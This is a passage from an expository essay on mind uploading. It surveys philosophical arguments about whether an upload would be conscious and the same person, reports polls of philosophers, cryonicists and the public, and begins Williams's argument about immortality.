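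Chalmers's general reply is that nobody has found a principled difference between biological and nonbiological systems that would explain why only biological ones are conscious. Seth's view does offer a difference, but it lacks evidence that this difference matters for experience. Such evidence is hard to get because every being that people confidently regard as conscious is also alive.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further by rejecting the assumption that brains produce consciousness, and they call mind uploading incoherent. In their view, which they call biological idealism, experience is the basic stuff of reality, and a living body is what an individual subject looks like from outside. To be a subject, a thing must be autopoietic, meaning it continually produces its own parts and boundary. They would accept a non-carbon life form that did this, but not a chip that does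 a neuron's job, so they think each replacement of a neuron with a chip removes part of the subject. The patient would go through "progressive depersonalization", with thoughts that felt more and more mechanical or foreign, until only a talking automaton was left.

Their case against the replacement argument depends on this metaphysics, which they defend mainly by arguing that physicalism cannot explain experience. They also offer some evidence from artificial limbs. Between 90% and 98% of amputees feel a phantom limb, and one user described wearing a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But an ordinary prosthesis does not send back the signals that the lost limb did, and surgery that restores some of those signals makes the prosthesis work and feel more natural, as a functionalist would expect. Amputees can also say that the prosthesis feels wrong, which Joe, by hypothesis,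 cannot do.

Bekkers and Ciaunica say their view is testable, because a patient with a fully silicon brain who behaved as before and reported no change would count against it. But they also predict that the patient's behaviour, which includes such reports, would stay the same throughout. As it stands, their theory predicts the result that is supposed to count against it.

### Why asking the upload would not help

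Other people can't find out whether an uploaded mind is conscious by asking it. When a person says "I'm conscious", a chain of events in the brain produces the words. A faithful emulation reproduces that chain, so it will say the same thing whether or not it feels anything. It will also insist on it under questioning and act just as hurt when people doubt it. If it said anything else, the engineers would conclude that they had made a mistake.

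Chalmers notes that a volunteer could in principle have the silicon backup and the switch installed, but he sees no point in the experiment, since everyone knows that the volunteer would report no change. He still expects such reports to convince people. Once friends and relatives have partly silicon brains and behave normally, he thinks, few people will seriously believe that these friends and relatives are zombies. He is probably right about what people would believe, but they would believe it just as firmly if it were false. Danaher mentions people with cochlear implants, and nobody doubts that they hear. But the implants feed signals into a living brain, so they do not show what happens when the brain itself is replaced.

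This weakens the safeguard for Nectome's customers who want 1,000 other people to try uploading first. If those uploads said they were happy, that would be good evidence that the emulations worked, but it wouldn't show that the uploads were conscious, because unconscious ones would say the same.

### What experts expected in 2025

Without a test for consciousness, the best guide may be the judgement of people who have thought about the question. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 of them in February and March 2025. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The remaining four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a "digital mind" as any computer system capable of subjective experience, whether or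 not it was modelled on a brain.

The median estimate that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%, and the most common answer was 100%. Participants also rated particular kinds of system:

| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle (median) | Will be the first digital mind (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Others, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |

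Participants' median estimate of the chance that nobody will ever create a digital mind was 20%. They thought brain simulations were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience but did not expect them soon, and one cited the failure of past projects to meet their goals.

The 88% is probably too high as a measure of expert opinion. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups on digital minds and warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find such minds plausible or important. They also cite a 2020 survey in which functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among philosophers of mind, but only 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

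The forecasts also add little independent evidence. Participants who explained why they thought digital minds were possible mostly cited a link between experience and functional organization, and their reasons included the gradual replacement argument. Someone who finds that argument weak should give the forecasts less weight.

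## Would the uploaded mind be the same person?

An upload could remember a dead woman's childhood, love her husband and sincerely believe that it was her, and still be somebody else. This is possible because "the same" has two meanings. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson gives the example of a perfect replica of the Rosetta Stone. It would match the original down to the atoms, but one stone would date from the second century BC and the other from today. The stones would be *qualitatively identical*, meaning exactly similar, but not *numerically identical*, because a thing is numerically identical only to itself. People who hope to escape death usually want numerical identity, because they want to go on existing themselves.

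Even if the argument about replacing neurons with chips shows that an upload would be conscious, the upload might not be the same person. Chalmers accepts that a perfect copy of a person can be somebody else.

### What has to continue

Most philosophers think that being the same person requires some sort of continuity over time, but they disagree about what has to continue. Hardly anyone thinks that a person must keep exactly the same matter, or that any being with the same kind of experiences would count as that person.

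According to psychological theories, which go back to John Locke, a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs, desires and character continue. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, distinguishes two versions. The wide version accepts any causal route from the earlier mind to the later one, including a scan and a computer file. The narrow version also requires the same "mental hardware", normally the brain, to keep supporting the mind, so someone can hold a psychological theory and still expect to die in the scanner. Weber thinks the narrow version has the best claim to be the standard view.

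Animalists think that people are biological organisms. An organism can exchange nearly all its atoms over the years, but Olson argues that no material thing can exchange all of them at once. Uploading transfers information but no matter, so on his view it could not move a person into a computer, just as a telegraph could not send a dog. He reaches the same conclusion if people are brains, because scanning a brain does not turn it into information.

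Others believe identity depends on a soul, or on some fact beyond the physical and psychological ones. A brain scan would not capture a soul. Even if God gave the computer one, nobody could check whether it was the dead person's.

Closest-continuer theorists hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, as long as it is close enough.

| Theory | Destructive uploading | Gradual uploading | Nondestructive uploading |
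|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological (wide) | Person survives | Person survives | Two candidates, so the theory needs another rule |
| Psychological (narrow) | Person dies | Person survives if the changing brain counts as one object | Person stays in the original body |
| Animalist | Person dies | Person may survive while the rest of the body lives | Person stays in the original body |
| Soul or further fact | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
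| Closest continuer | Person survives | Person survives | Person stays in the original body |

No theory of personal identity won a majority in a 2009 survey of philosophers. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, tests the theories by asking what people would choose. In one case, aliens warn you that you will have a severe stroke within twelve hours. They cannot prevent it, but they can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, and only one of the two bodies may live. Most people Walker asked would rather the replica lived, and he thinks this makes sense even for someone completely selfish. In another case, scientists discover that aliens have been vaporizing everyone's body each night and replacing it with an exact copy, but few people would conclude from this that they were born that morning and had no children.

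These cases count against the view that the body is all that matters. They are weaker evidence that a replica would be the same person, because people might want their memories and projects to continue whether or not the replica would be them. Walker's polling was also informal, and he admits that some defenders of the bodily view will not be persuaded.

### Two arguments that cannot both be right

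Chalmers gives one argument that destructive uploading kills the person and another that it does not. The pessimistic argument starts with a man called Dave, whose brain a laboratory uploads without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will naturally think that he is the original and that Dave's friends and possessions are still his. So:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
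2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

A closest-continuer theorist rejects premise 2. While BioDave is alive, he is Dave's closest continuer, but if the scan destroys him, DigiDave is. The drawback is that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happened to a separate body, even if DigiDave is exactly the same in both cases.

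An optimist could instead reject premise 1 and say that DigiDave is Dave even when BioDave survives. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, and if both are Dave, they must be the same person. That is hard to accept, because one could be asleep while the other is awake.

Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat the case as fission. The usual example is a person whose two brain hemispheres are put into separate bodies and both work well. It seems arbitrary to say that only one of the resulting people is the original, and impossible to say that both are. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that the original person is identical to neither, but has the relation that matters for survival to both. An optimist who accepts this can agree that DigiDave is not strictly Dave and still hold that Dave has survived.

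The optimistic argument starts with gradual uploading. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits every month for 100 months, and he stays conscious throughout. Chalmers argues in two stages, which together run:

1. Each month, the person after the replacement is the same as the person before it.
2. If that is true of every month, the person at the end is Dave.
3. So Dave survives gradual uploading.
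4. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading.
5. Therefore, Dave survives instant destructive uploading.

Rejecting premise 1 means saying that replacing a particular 1% of a brain can end a person. Surgeons could make the steps smaller, until replacing a single neuron made the difference between life and death. Since neurons die all the time, people might then be dying without anyone noticing. A pessimist could say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave slowly dies over the 100 months, but then everyone might be slowly dying through the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain.

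Premise 4 is easier to attack. Chalmers defends it by speeding up the replacement from months to hours, minutes and finally seconds, and asking where the difference in principle would lie. He admits that the case gets weaker near the end, when surgeons replace such large pieces at once that Dave's stream of consciousness may no longer be continuous. A pessimist can say that identity depends on the intermediate stages. In the same way, people tend to think that the ship of Theseus remains the same ship if its owners replace the planks over many years, but that a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

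Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He would be happy to upload gradually.

### Ann's week

The theories are easier to compare when the original person and the upload coexist for a few days. Suppose Ann is terminally ill. A laboratory scans her brain on Monday without harming it. Technicians start running the scan on Tuesday, and Ann dies on Friday. The upload remembers Ann's life up to the scan and nothing she did afterwards.

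For an animalist this is simple. Ann dies on Friday, and the upload is a new person who has existed since Tuesday.

A wide psychological theory has trouble with Tuesday, when both the woman in the bed and the upload are psychologically continuous with the Ann of Monday. The usual solution is to add a rule that psychological continuity preserves a person only if it does not branch. By that rule, neither of the two is Ann. Olson points out that this makes nondestructive uploading fatal. Ann would cease to exist when a technician in another building started a program, and the woman in the bed would be a new person with false memories of having been alive for decades. Anyone could likewise cease to exist mid-sentence if Martians were secretly copying their brain. Supporters of the theory could make an exception for whoever has the original body, but they had said that bodily continuity was unnecessary.

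On a closest-continuer theory, Ann is the woman in the bed from Tuesday to Friday. When that woman dies, the upload may be the closest continuer left. Ann would then become the upload on Friday, even though nothing in the computer had changed and the mind running there had been somebody else until then. A rule that Ann cannot become a mind that was already somebody else would prevent this, but it would be another rule added to avoid an awkward result.

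Parfit's approach is to stop asking which of them is Ann. He imagined a machine that scans and destroys a traveller's body on Earth and builds an exact copy on Mars, and then a newer model that leaves the original alive. He argued that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character, which he called relation R, and that one person can have this relation to two later people. On Monday, Ann has it to both the woman who will die on Friday and the upload. She therefore has what matters in survival, even if neither of them is strictly her.

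This is less comforting by Thursday, because nothing Ann has thought or felt since the scan will reach the upload. A follower of Parfit could tell her that she is losing only a few days of memories, as people sometimes do after a head injury. Ann might reply that she is about to stop existing and that another woman's good health does not help her. Parfit's view requires her to believe that she has nothing to lose beyond the continuity she has already secured, and many people cannot believe this about their own death.

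Supporters of *branching identity* make the bolder claim that a stream of consciousness can itself divide and continue in two places. On this view, Ann should expect on Monday both to go on living in her bed and to wake up in the computer. After the scan, the two branches have separate experiences, and on Friday one of them dies. Supporters therefore prefer destructive uploading, which leaves nobody behind to die.

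Their main evidence comes from patients whose surgeons cut most of the connections between the brain's hemispheres to treat epilepsy. Supporters think these patients have two streams of consciousness and that both continue the original one. Even if they are right, each hemisphere was part of the patient's brain before the operation, whereas no part of Ann's brain goes into the computer. The most cautious version of the theory also covers only uploads that start at the moment of the scan, so it leaves open whether an upload started a day later would continue Ann's consciousness.

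The upload's conviction that it is the same person does not settle whether it is. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* points out that the usual judgement is lopsided. The upload remembers agreeing to the procedure and feels that it worked, but people conclude that the upload is wrong because the person in the original body feels that it failed. This is a fair objection to relying on testimony, since both remember being Ann on Monday, but it doesn't change the fact that only one of them has Ann's body.

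Walker tries to accommodate both sides by distinguishing types from tokens. *Hamlet* is a type, and each printed copy is a token of it. The manuscript in Shakespeare's handwriting is lost, but the play survives in other copies. Walker thinks people are like this too. The dying Ann is the same type and the same token as the Ann of a month ago, while the upload is only the same type. When the original token ends on Friday, the type continues in the upload.

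This distinction explains why Ann has a better claim to her own house than the upload does, and why the upload is more than a stranger. Walker thinks it can be rational to give up one's token for a large enough benefit, such as avoiding the stroke. But Ann could accept the distinction and still not know how much to mind losing her token. Readers rarely care which copy of *Hamlet* they have, because a book, unlike Ann, has no point of view that could end.

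Walker also gives a practical argument against tying identity to the body. If the law treated every replica as a new person, a murderer who believed he would survive copying could kill his rival and then enter a replicator that destroyed his body, and the replica would be legally innocent. A later paper, *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, applies the type and token account to legal and moral responsibility. The murder case is a good reason for courts to hold replicas responsible, but a useful legal rule could still be wrong about who has survived.

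### What kind of thing could move into a computer?

Another objection is that uploading makes it impossible to distinguish bringing someone back from making a copy. Olson imagines that two societies own a scan of Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The Austrian society wants to bring Wittgenstein himself back to attract visitors. The British society wants to question him about his work but thinks he has suffered enough for philosophy, so it wants only a replica. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing and run the scan on a computer. If running the scan is enough to bring Wittgenstein back, the British society cannot make only a replica.

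The same problem would arise if a future AI reconstructed Einstein from letters, recordings and medical data. Chalmers writes that an optimist would compare this to Einstein waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that the AI had at best made a copy.

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks that uploading could work only if the difference between an original and a copy did not apply to minds. As a child, he was puzzled that a page his father had faxed was still in the machine. A fax machine sends only the information on the page. Someone can scan a novel, destroy the paper and still have the novel, because a novel is an abstract object that can exist in many copies at once. Doing the same to a painting, which is a single physical thing, leaves only a picture of it. A person could therefore be uploaded only if people, like novels, were abstract objects.

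If people are like novels, branching is no longer a puzzle, because Ann and her upload would be two copies of one person, just as two paperbacks are copies of one book. Olson objects that abstract patterns cannot act or change, whereas people think, fall asleep and wake up. Goldwater replies that an author can revise a novel, and that an abstract person could act through the physical things that embody it, as believers in souls say they run when their bodies run. He claims only that defenders of uploading need something like this, not that it succeeds. His conclusion is too strong for anyone who agrees with Parfit, because they can accept that the upload is numerically a different person and still want to upload.

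Olson suggests that the best defence may be a theory in which objects have parts in time as well as in space. On this theory, any collection of such parts makes up a further object, so one object consists of Ann until Monday and the upload from Tuesday. But another consists of the early part of a trout's life and the later part of a turkey's, and Goldwater points out that no trout has thereby turned into a turkey. Likewise, the existence of an object that includes both Ann and the upload does not show that Ann became the upload.

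Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, finds problems with five accounts of what an upload would be: nothing at all (because there are no selves), an immaterial soul, a computer or part of one, a pattern, or a simulated object. He also doubts that copying someone's mental states could move that person into a computer, whichever account of people is correct. The lack of a good account of uploads is a reason not to be confident that uploading would work, but it is weaker evidence that uploading is impossible, since philosophers don't agree on what ordinary people are either.

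### Is gradual uploading any safer?

Many people think they would survive gradual uploading but not destructive scanning, which philosophers often call "scan-and-copy". Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this combination makes no sense. They assume that both methods produce identical brains made of billions of artificial neurons. They then connect the two through a third method, in which flipping a switch replaces every neuron at once.

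Scan-and-copy differs from instant replacement mainly in where the new brain is. Even an artificial neuron installed inside the skull sits a tiny distance from the one it replaces, and it would be odd if a person could survive a move of 93 centimetres but not 94. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Replacing a human brain at 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days, and surgeons could go slightly faster with each operation until they were replacing every neuron at once. If no particular distance or speed determines whether the person survives, they survive all three procedures or none of them.

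Weber replies that the speed of replacement often does matter. A car is still the same car if a garage replaces its parts one by one over the years, but not if the garage throws everything away and builds the same model from new parts. According to Weber, an object persists through *immanent causation*, in which its earlier states cause its own later states. A new part has to work with the others for some time before it belongs to the object and can help cause those later states.

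He illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts. Each new part takes three units of time to become an established one. If someone replaces r parts per unit of time, then once the process is under way, 3r parts are still new at any moment. The share of the next state that established parts cause is therefore

1 − 3r/100.

The share is 97% when r is 1, 85% when r is 5, 70% when r is 10, and zero if someone replaces all 100 parts at once. On this account, gradual uploading slowly turns one brain from flesh into silicon, whereas the other two methods destroy a brain and make another. So anyone who accepts the narrow psychological theory has a reason to choose the gradual method. Some animalists do too, since replacing the brain bit by bit may leave the rest of the organism alive.

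Weber's reply shows that preferring gradual uploading is reasonable, but not that it is correct. His model assumes that a part needs time to become established, and Wiley and Koene could ask why a perfect artificial neuron would need any. Weber must also accept either an exact speed of replacement at which the person stops surviving or a range of speeds for which there is no definite answer. He thinks such a range is possible and that people reject it because they cannot imagine what half-surviving would feel like. None of this matters under the wide psychological theory, because a scan provides all the continuity that theory requires.

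The philosophers Joe Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about gradual uploading as well. As Goldwater reports their argument, however slow the process is, there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a new being is born. Chalmers answers that there is no such moment if surgeons replace neurons one at a time. Goldwater thinks the two sides are describing different procedures. If a computer elsewhere collects data about a brain and then runs a model of it, the model has to start at some point. If surgeons replace the parts of a brain in place, nothing new starts, but Goldwater thinks nobody has been uploaded either, because the patient would be a cyborg who had not been transferred anywhere.

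In other versions of gradual uploading, the replacement parts are programs on an outside computer that communicates with the remaining brain by radio. The mind would end up in the computer without being copied all at once. But restoring the person from a backup or moving them to another server would still mean copying a file. Someone who trusts only the gradual method should therefore think they can live only as long as one continuously repaired machine, and that a backup would be somebody else. This is much less than the immortality most advocates have in mind.

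The gradual method also does little for people who are already dead, because the brain has to be working while surgeons replace it. Chalmers suggests reviving a preserved brain first and then uploading it gradually. Anyone who could revive it could probably also cure whatever the person died of, so uploading would no longer be the only way to save them.

### The experience of being someone

In *Should You Upload Your Mind?*, Gäb (2023) argues that all these theories leave out what a dying person wants to know. Gäb can imagine having a different body, different memories or a different character and still being himself. He cares about whether any future experiences will be his, a quality he calls "mineness". If a cable connected two people's brains so that the second saw, felt and thought exactly what the first did, there would still be two experiences, one belonging to each person. So the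 contents of a mind do not seem to determine whose mind it is, and a copy of those contents might not belong to the original person.

From a first-person perspective, the question seems to have a definite answer. Either Gäb's experience will continue after the scan, as it does after a night's sleep, or it will stop. Other people can't tell which, because the upload will claim to be him in both cases. Without a theory of what makes an experience belong to a particular person, uploading is, in Gäb's words, "a shot in the dark".

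This argument expresses the fear behind many objections to uploading, but it may apply too broadly. Gäb admits that he does not know how his own self lasts from one day to the next, so the argument casts as much doubt on surviving sleep as on surviving a scan. It also depends on what he can imagine, and being able to imagine waking up as an eighteenth-century fisherman is weak evidence that someone could have been one. If there is no separate self behind a person's body and mental life, the scan cannot leave one behind.

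Gäb concludes that a dying person should probably accept the offer of uploading, since they have nothing to lose. They have nothing to lose only if death is the worst possible outcome, and people who fear a simulated hell think it isn't.

### Whose hell would it be?

Suppose that Ann's upload is conscious and that its digital afterlife becomes unbearable from Saturday onwards. If animalism is true, Ann died on Friday, and the person suffering is someone else, who has existed for less than a week, remembers Ann's life and believes that she is Ann. Her pain is just as bad as Ann's would have been, and learning that she is not Ann would not lessen it.

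Doubts about identity therefore weaken Ann's selfish reasons to fear a simulated hell and to hope for a simulated paradise by the same amount. If the upload would be somebody else, then that person, not Ann, would suffer or enjoy whatever happened there.

She is less safe under other theories. If Parfit is right, on Monday she should care about the upload's future roughly as much as her own, even though the upload will not strictly be her. If consciousness can branch, on Monday she should expect to wake up in the afterlife and experience it. By Thursday she knows that she is the branch in the bed and that whatever happens in the computer will happen to the other branch.

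Suffering would be possible under all of these theories, however they count people. If a company ran a thousand instances of Ann, Walker would call them a thousand tokens of one type, and Goldwater's view would allow them all to be the same person. Either way, there would be a thousand streams of experience, and each could contain pain. A company could also create these instances from a harmless scan while the original Ann was alive and well. She might never feel anything that happened to them, or even know that they existed.

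If pessimists about identity are right that an uploaded mind would be a different person, then anyone who agrees to be uploaded is putting someone else at risk of being trapped forever in a simulation. That person does not exist yet and so cannot refuse.

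## What do philosophers, cryonics practitioners and the public think of uploading?

About twice as many philosophers think uploading would kill the person as think the person would survive. Among people who work in brain preservation, about three times as many expect survival as expect death. Neither group can check whether an upload would be the original person, so these polls are poor evidence on that question. They are better evidence about whom the idea attracts and what people would want from a digital afterlife.

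### Survival or death?

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey went to 7,685 academic philosophers around the world, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. The table counts everyone who accepted an answer or leaned towards it.

| Question | Survival, or yes | Death, or no | Other | Answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading: survival or death? | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter: survival or death? | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% | 1,575 |
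| Immortality: would you choose it? | 44.9% | 41.3% | 13.6% | 1,113 |

The teletransporter, like Parfit's, rebuilds the traveller out of new matter. The traveller still ends up with a living brain, whereas an upload might not be conscious at all. Only 39.2% of the philosophers thought that some future AI systems will be conscious, and such doubts probably explain part of the 14-point gap between the two figures for death. Differences in who answered could explain another part. Everyone received the teletransporter question, but the organizers put the uploading question to a random sixth of respondents, and most of the others who answered it had volunteered for extra questions.

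In the same survey, 43.7% favoured a psychological view of personal identity, far more than the share who thought a person could survive uploading. Some of them must therefore hold the narrow version of that view, which requires the same brain, or doubt that a computer could have a mind. The question described uploading only as replacing the brain with a digital emulation and did not specify how fast. Chalmers would happily upload gradually but hesitate before a destructive scan, so he could reasonably have given either answer.

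The organizers think it's unclear whether philosophers' views tend to converge on the truth, so they don't offer the results as a guide to it. The immortality question didn't mention uploading, but the even split suggests that many philosophers would turn down endless life even if they were sure of surviving.

People who work in biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them, are much more optimistic. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, invited 46 of them to answer a questionnaire and received 22 replies. Most respondents were researchers, and 73% had been involved in the field for more than five years. Their average estimate of the chance that a method would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier was 62% for whole brain emulation, 53% for rebuilding the brain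 with molecular machines and 23% for repairing its cells in place. Of the 22, 14 expected emulation to arrive first.

Respondents had to assume that the preservation organizations had survived and that technology had advanced far enough for any method that would ever be practical. A method also counted as a success if it worked on a single well-preserved person. The 62% is therefore not a customer's chance of being revived, but it is still well above the 40% median that neuroscientists gave for a similar question in 2024.

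The practitioners also considered whether the best possible emulation would be a real revival with "continuity of experience". Of the 22 who answered, 16 (73%) thought it would, with 13 mostly or fully expecting it and three leaning that way. Five (23%) at least leaned towards thinking it would not, and one was unsure. The question was about the respondent's own revival, but people with no interest in being preserved could answer as they imagined a customer they knew would, so some answers may be guesses about what somebody else thinks.

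McKenzie and colleagues admit their sample is biased. They recruited speakers from a biostasis conference and people in their own professional networks, who chose to enter the field and may have money or research funding at stake. Respondents may also have given answers they thought their colleagues would like. Several of the researchers also run or work for preservation organizations. There were so few replies that each one accounts for 4.5 percentage points in the results.

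Cryonicists in general are more divided. In Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, about half of respondents said that a digital copy made by destructive scanning would be them "in the ways that you feel matter", and 43% said they would care as much about their uploaded self in 200 years as about themselves today. About 45% thought that nothing non-organic could be conscious even in principle, which would rule out a conscious upload on an ordinary computer. According to the survey's write-up, people on each side tend to regard the other as delusional.

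The wording of the questions must explain some of the difference between cryonicists and philosophers, since a follower of Parfit could say yes to the cryonicists' question and still not answer "survival" to the philosophers'. Selection probably matters too, since people who think a preserved brain can only yield a copy have less reason to pay for preservation.

Even a poll of uploads would mostly show what the originals had believed about uploading. As one practitioner pointed out, a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic about its survival, while an emulation of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn that it was running on a computer.

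### Who approves of uploading?

Most experiments on the wider public come from a University of Helsinki group that studies moral approval. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 people. The participants were 268 Americans recruited online, 381 visitors to a Finnish public library (across two studies) and 303 Finnish students.

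All participants read a version of Moravec's thought experiment in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that do the surgeon's work. His body goes limp, and he wakes up inside a computer. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal".

Because the scientist wakes up, the story assumes that a person can survive uploading, which philosophers dispute. Someone could approve of what he did in the story and still think that a real upload would be a copy.

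Changing the details of the story made no measurable difference. In the first library study, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In the second, he swallowed a capsule instead of using a needle, and the researchers varied whether his heart stopped and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. But each version had only about 40 to 55 readers, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

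Differences between the readers mattered more:

- **Purity.** In all four studies, people who cared more about moral purity (for example, who valued chastity) were more likely to condemn the scientist.
- **Disgust.** People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters also condemned him more, in both studies that reported this. Disgust at germs made no difference.
- **Science fiction.** Fans approved more in all four studies. Either the stories make uploading seem less strange, or people who are already open to such ideas enjoy the stories.
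- **Religion.** Religious Americans disapproved more. In Finland, religion had no separate effect after the researchers accounted for moral values.

These traits leave most of the disagreement unexplained. Among the students, purity, sexual disgust and interest in science fiction together accounted for about 9% of the variation in approval.

In the second library study, people who feared death more also approved of uploading more, and Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people see uploading as a way to extend life. This is plausible, but the link was weak and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took disgust into account. They also report that people who condemned suicide were more likely to approve of uploading. But they describe higher scores on their suicide scale as meaning greater acceptance of suicide, and higher scores went with approval. Unless that description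 is a mistake, people who accepted suicide were more likely to approve of uploading.

Some AI safety researchers have worried that uploading would appeal to callous people who wanted power over others. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues tested this in *The dark path to eternal life* (2021) by giving the story to 1,007 native English speakers. They had predicted that people with psychopathic traits would approve of uploading more, but this link was weak and disappeared when they refined their statistical model. They then tested Machiavellianism, a tendency towards calculated self-interest and manipulation, and found a more robust link.

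Their conclusion that the results support the worry is too strong. The correlation between Machiavellianism and approval was 0.18, so Machiavellianism accounts for only about 3% of the variation in approval. Someone can also approve of a fictional scientist without wanting to be uploaded, let alone planning to exploit other people.

Sexual disgust had a larger correlation, −0.32. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo says that the group has found this link repeatedly but "cannot make heads or tails" of it.

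*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) examined the same 1,007 people's beliefs about death. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval of uploading was 4.58 among people who did not believe in an afterlife, 4.21 among those who were unsure and 3.91 among believers. All three averages are near the midpoint of 4, so even believers were close to neutral on average. People who felt strongly that their lives mattered also approved less, whatever they believed about an afterlife.

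Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people who believe in an afterlife may condemn uploading because they see it as a kind of suicide, or as taking a decision that belongs to God. Having no need of a digital afterlife would not alone explain the condemnation, they point out, since people who don't need glasses don't condemn those who wear them. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they say the reasons remain unclear.

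### What people hope for and fear

McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger of having one's mind run on an operating system controlled by someone whose interests differ from one's own. They note that this may be more worrying for people who think they would survive uploading as the emulation.

The cryonics survey tested a version of this fear. Respondents imagined being revived after 250 years and learning that someone had scanned their stored brain and was using the simulated mind to run space probes and do other menial work. A third of those who found this plausible were very bothered by it.

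Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, asked members of the public about their hopes and fears in more detail. They built a website, "Afterlives", that used clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma* to tell the stories of two uploaded men. The 128 participants took an average of 71 minutes to watch the clips and answer questions along the way.

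After seeing the stories, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter in an earlier online survey of 82 people. The difference doesn't show that the public has become more open to uploading, because the samples were small and the later group had just spent an hour watching clips about two sympathetic characters. No control group answered the questions without seeing the clips.

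Most participants thought life as an upload would be worth living, but most were also troubled by the thought of no longer being strictly human. Just over half wanted a physical body. Living as an avatar in a digital afterlife was the least popular option.

Participants also ranked their top three hopes and fears from lists the researchers wrote. A first choice earned three points, a second choice two and a third choice one.

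| Main hopes | Points | Main fears | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being there for loved ones after death | 165 | Mental abuse or torture | 95 |
| Greater happiness and well-being | 98 | Life losing its meaning | 71 |
| No physical pain | 81 | Hacking or loss of privacy | 66 |
| Continuing to learn and develop | 75 | Being just a copy or clone | 66 |

Ownership of one's mind came just behind, with 64 points. Like torture and hacking, it is a fear about other people having power over the upload. Together, these three fears received 225 of the 717 points given to fears, or 31%, so loss of control worried people much more than being a copy did. The clips may have contributed to this, since the researchers chose them partly to show the darker side of uploading.

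The list did not include being unable to leave, so we don't know how many people worried about it. Participants raised it when explaining their choice between living for ever and having "a fixed term of extra life which you decide". The fixed term was the most popular, at 41%. Over a third chose immortality, and around a quarter wanted neither.

Thornton and colleagues list nine fears that led people to prefer the fixed term, including a "life sentence" with no option to die. They do not report how many people mentioned each fear. One participant wrote, "With immortality you would have no choice but to live", and added that this could be worse than dying. Another found a very long life appealing, but only with the power to end it.

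These two people may want much the same thing, an open-ended life that they can choose to end, but that was not one of the options. The fixed term was both finite and under the person's control, so it could have been popular because people want life to end eventually or because they want to decide when it ends.

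## Would a digital life without end be worth having?

The participant who feared having "no choice but to live" was worried about what John Danaher, in an article for the IEET, calls necessary immortality, a life that must continue whatever the person wants. He contrasts it with a life in which people never age but can still die in accidents or attacks, and with one in which nothing can kill them but they can periodically choose to end their lives. In his experience, most advocates of life extension want a life that can end, whereas traditional ideas of heaven and hell often seem to require necessary immortality.

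Uploading could not make anyone incapable of dying, because an upload needs working hardware and energy, and nobody can guarantee either for ever. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, note that it is hard to see how any purely physical being could be invulnerable to death. Perry (2004) adds that someone who kept growing and kept all their memories would need storage that expanded without limit, and nobody knows whether the universe has room for it.

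A finite life can still seem endless to the person living it. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a biological brain would experience 100,000 years in a century. If it could not leave, it would get little comfort from knowing that the power must eventually fail. Philosophers' arguments about immortality therefore matter for uploads, provided those arguments also apply to very long finite lives.

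### Williams's dilemma

The best-known argument against immortality applies to very long lives. The British philosopher Bernard Williams made it in "The Makropulos Case", an essay named after a play by Karel Čapek. The heroine, Elina Makropulos, is the daughter of a sixteenth-century court physician who tried an elixir of life on her. At 342 she still has the body of a middle-aged woman, but she finds everything joyless. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies. Williams thought anybody who lived long enough would end up in the same position.

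He distinguished between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire depends on being alive, such as wanting sunshine for tomorrow's hike. A categorical desire gives someone a reason to be alive, such as wanting to see their children grow up or finish a novel. Simplified a little from Pereira and Timmerman's reconstruction, his argument runs:

1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire they have.
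2. After that, they will either have no categorical desires or have developed new ones.
3. If they have none, they will be intolerably bored and have no reason to go on living.
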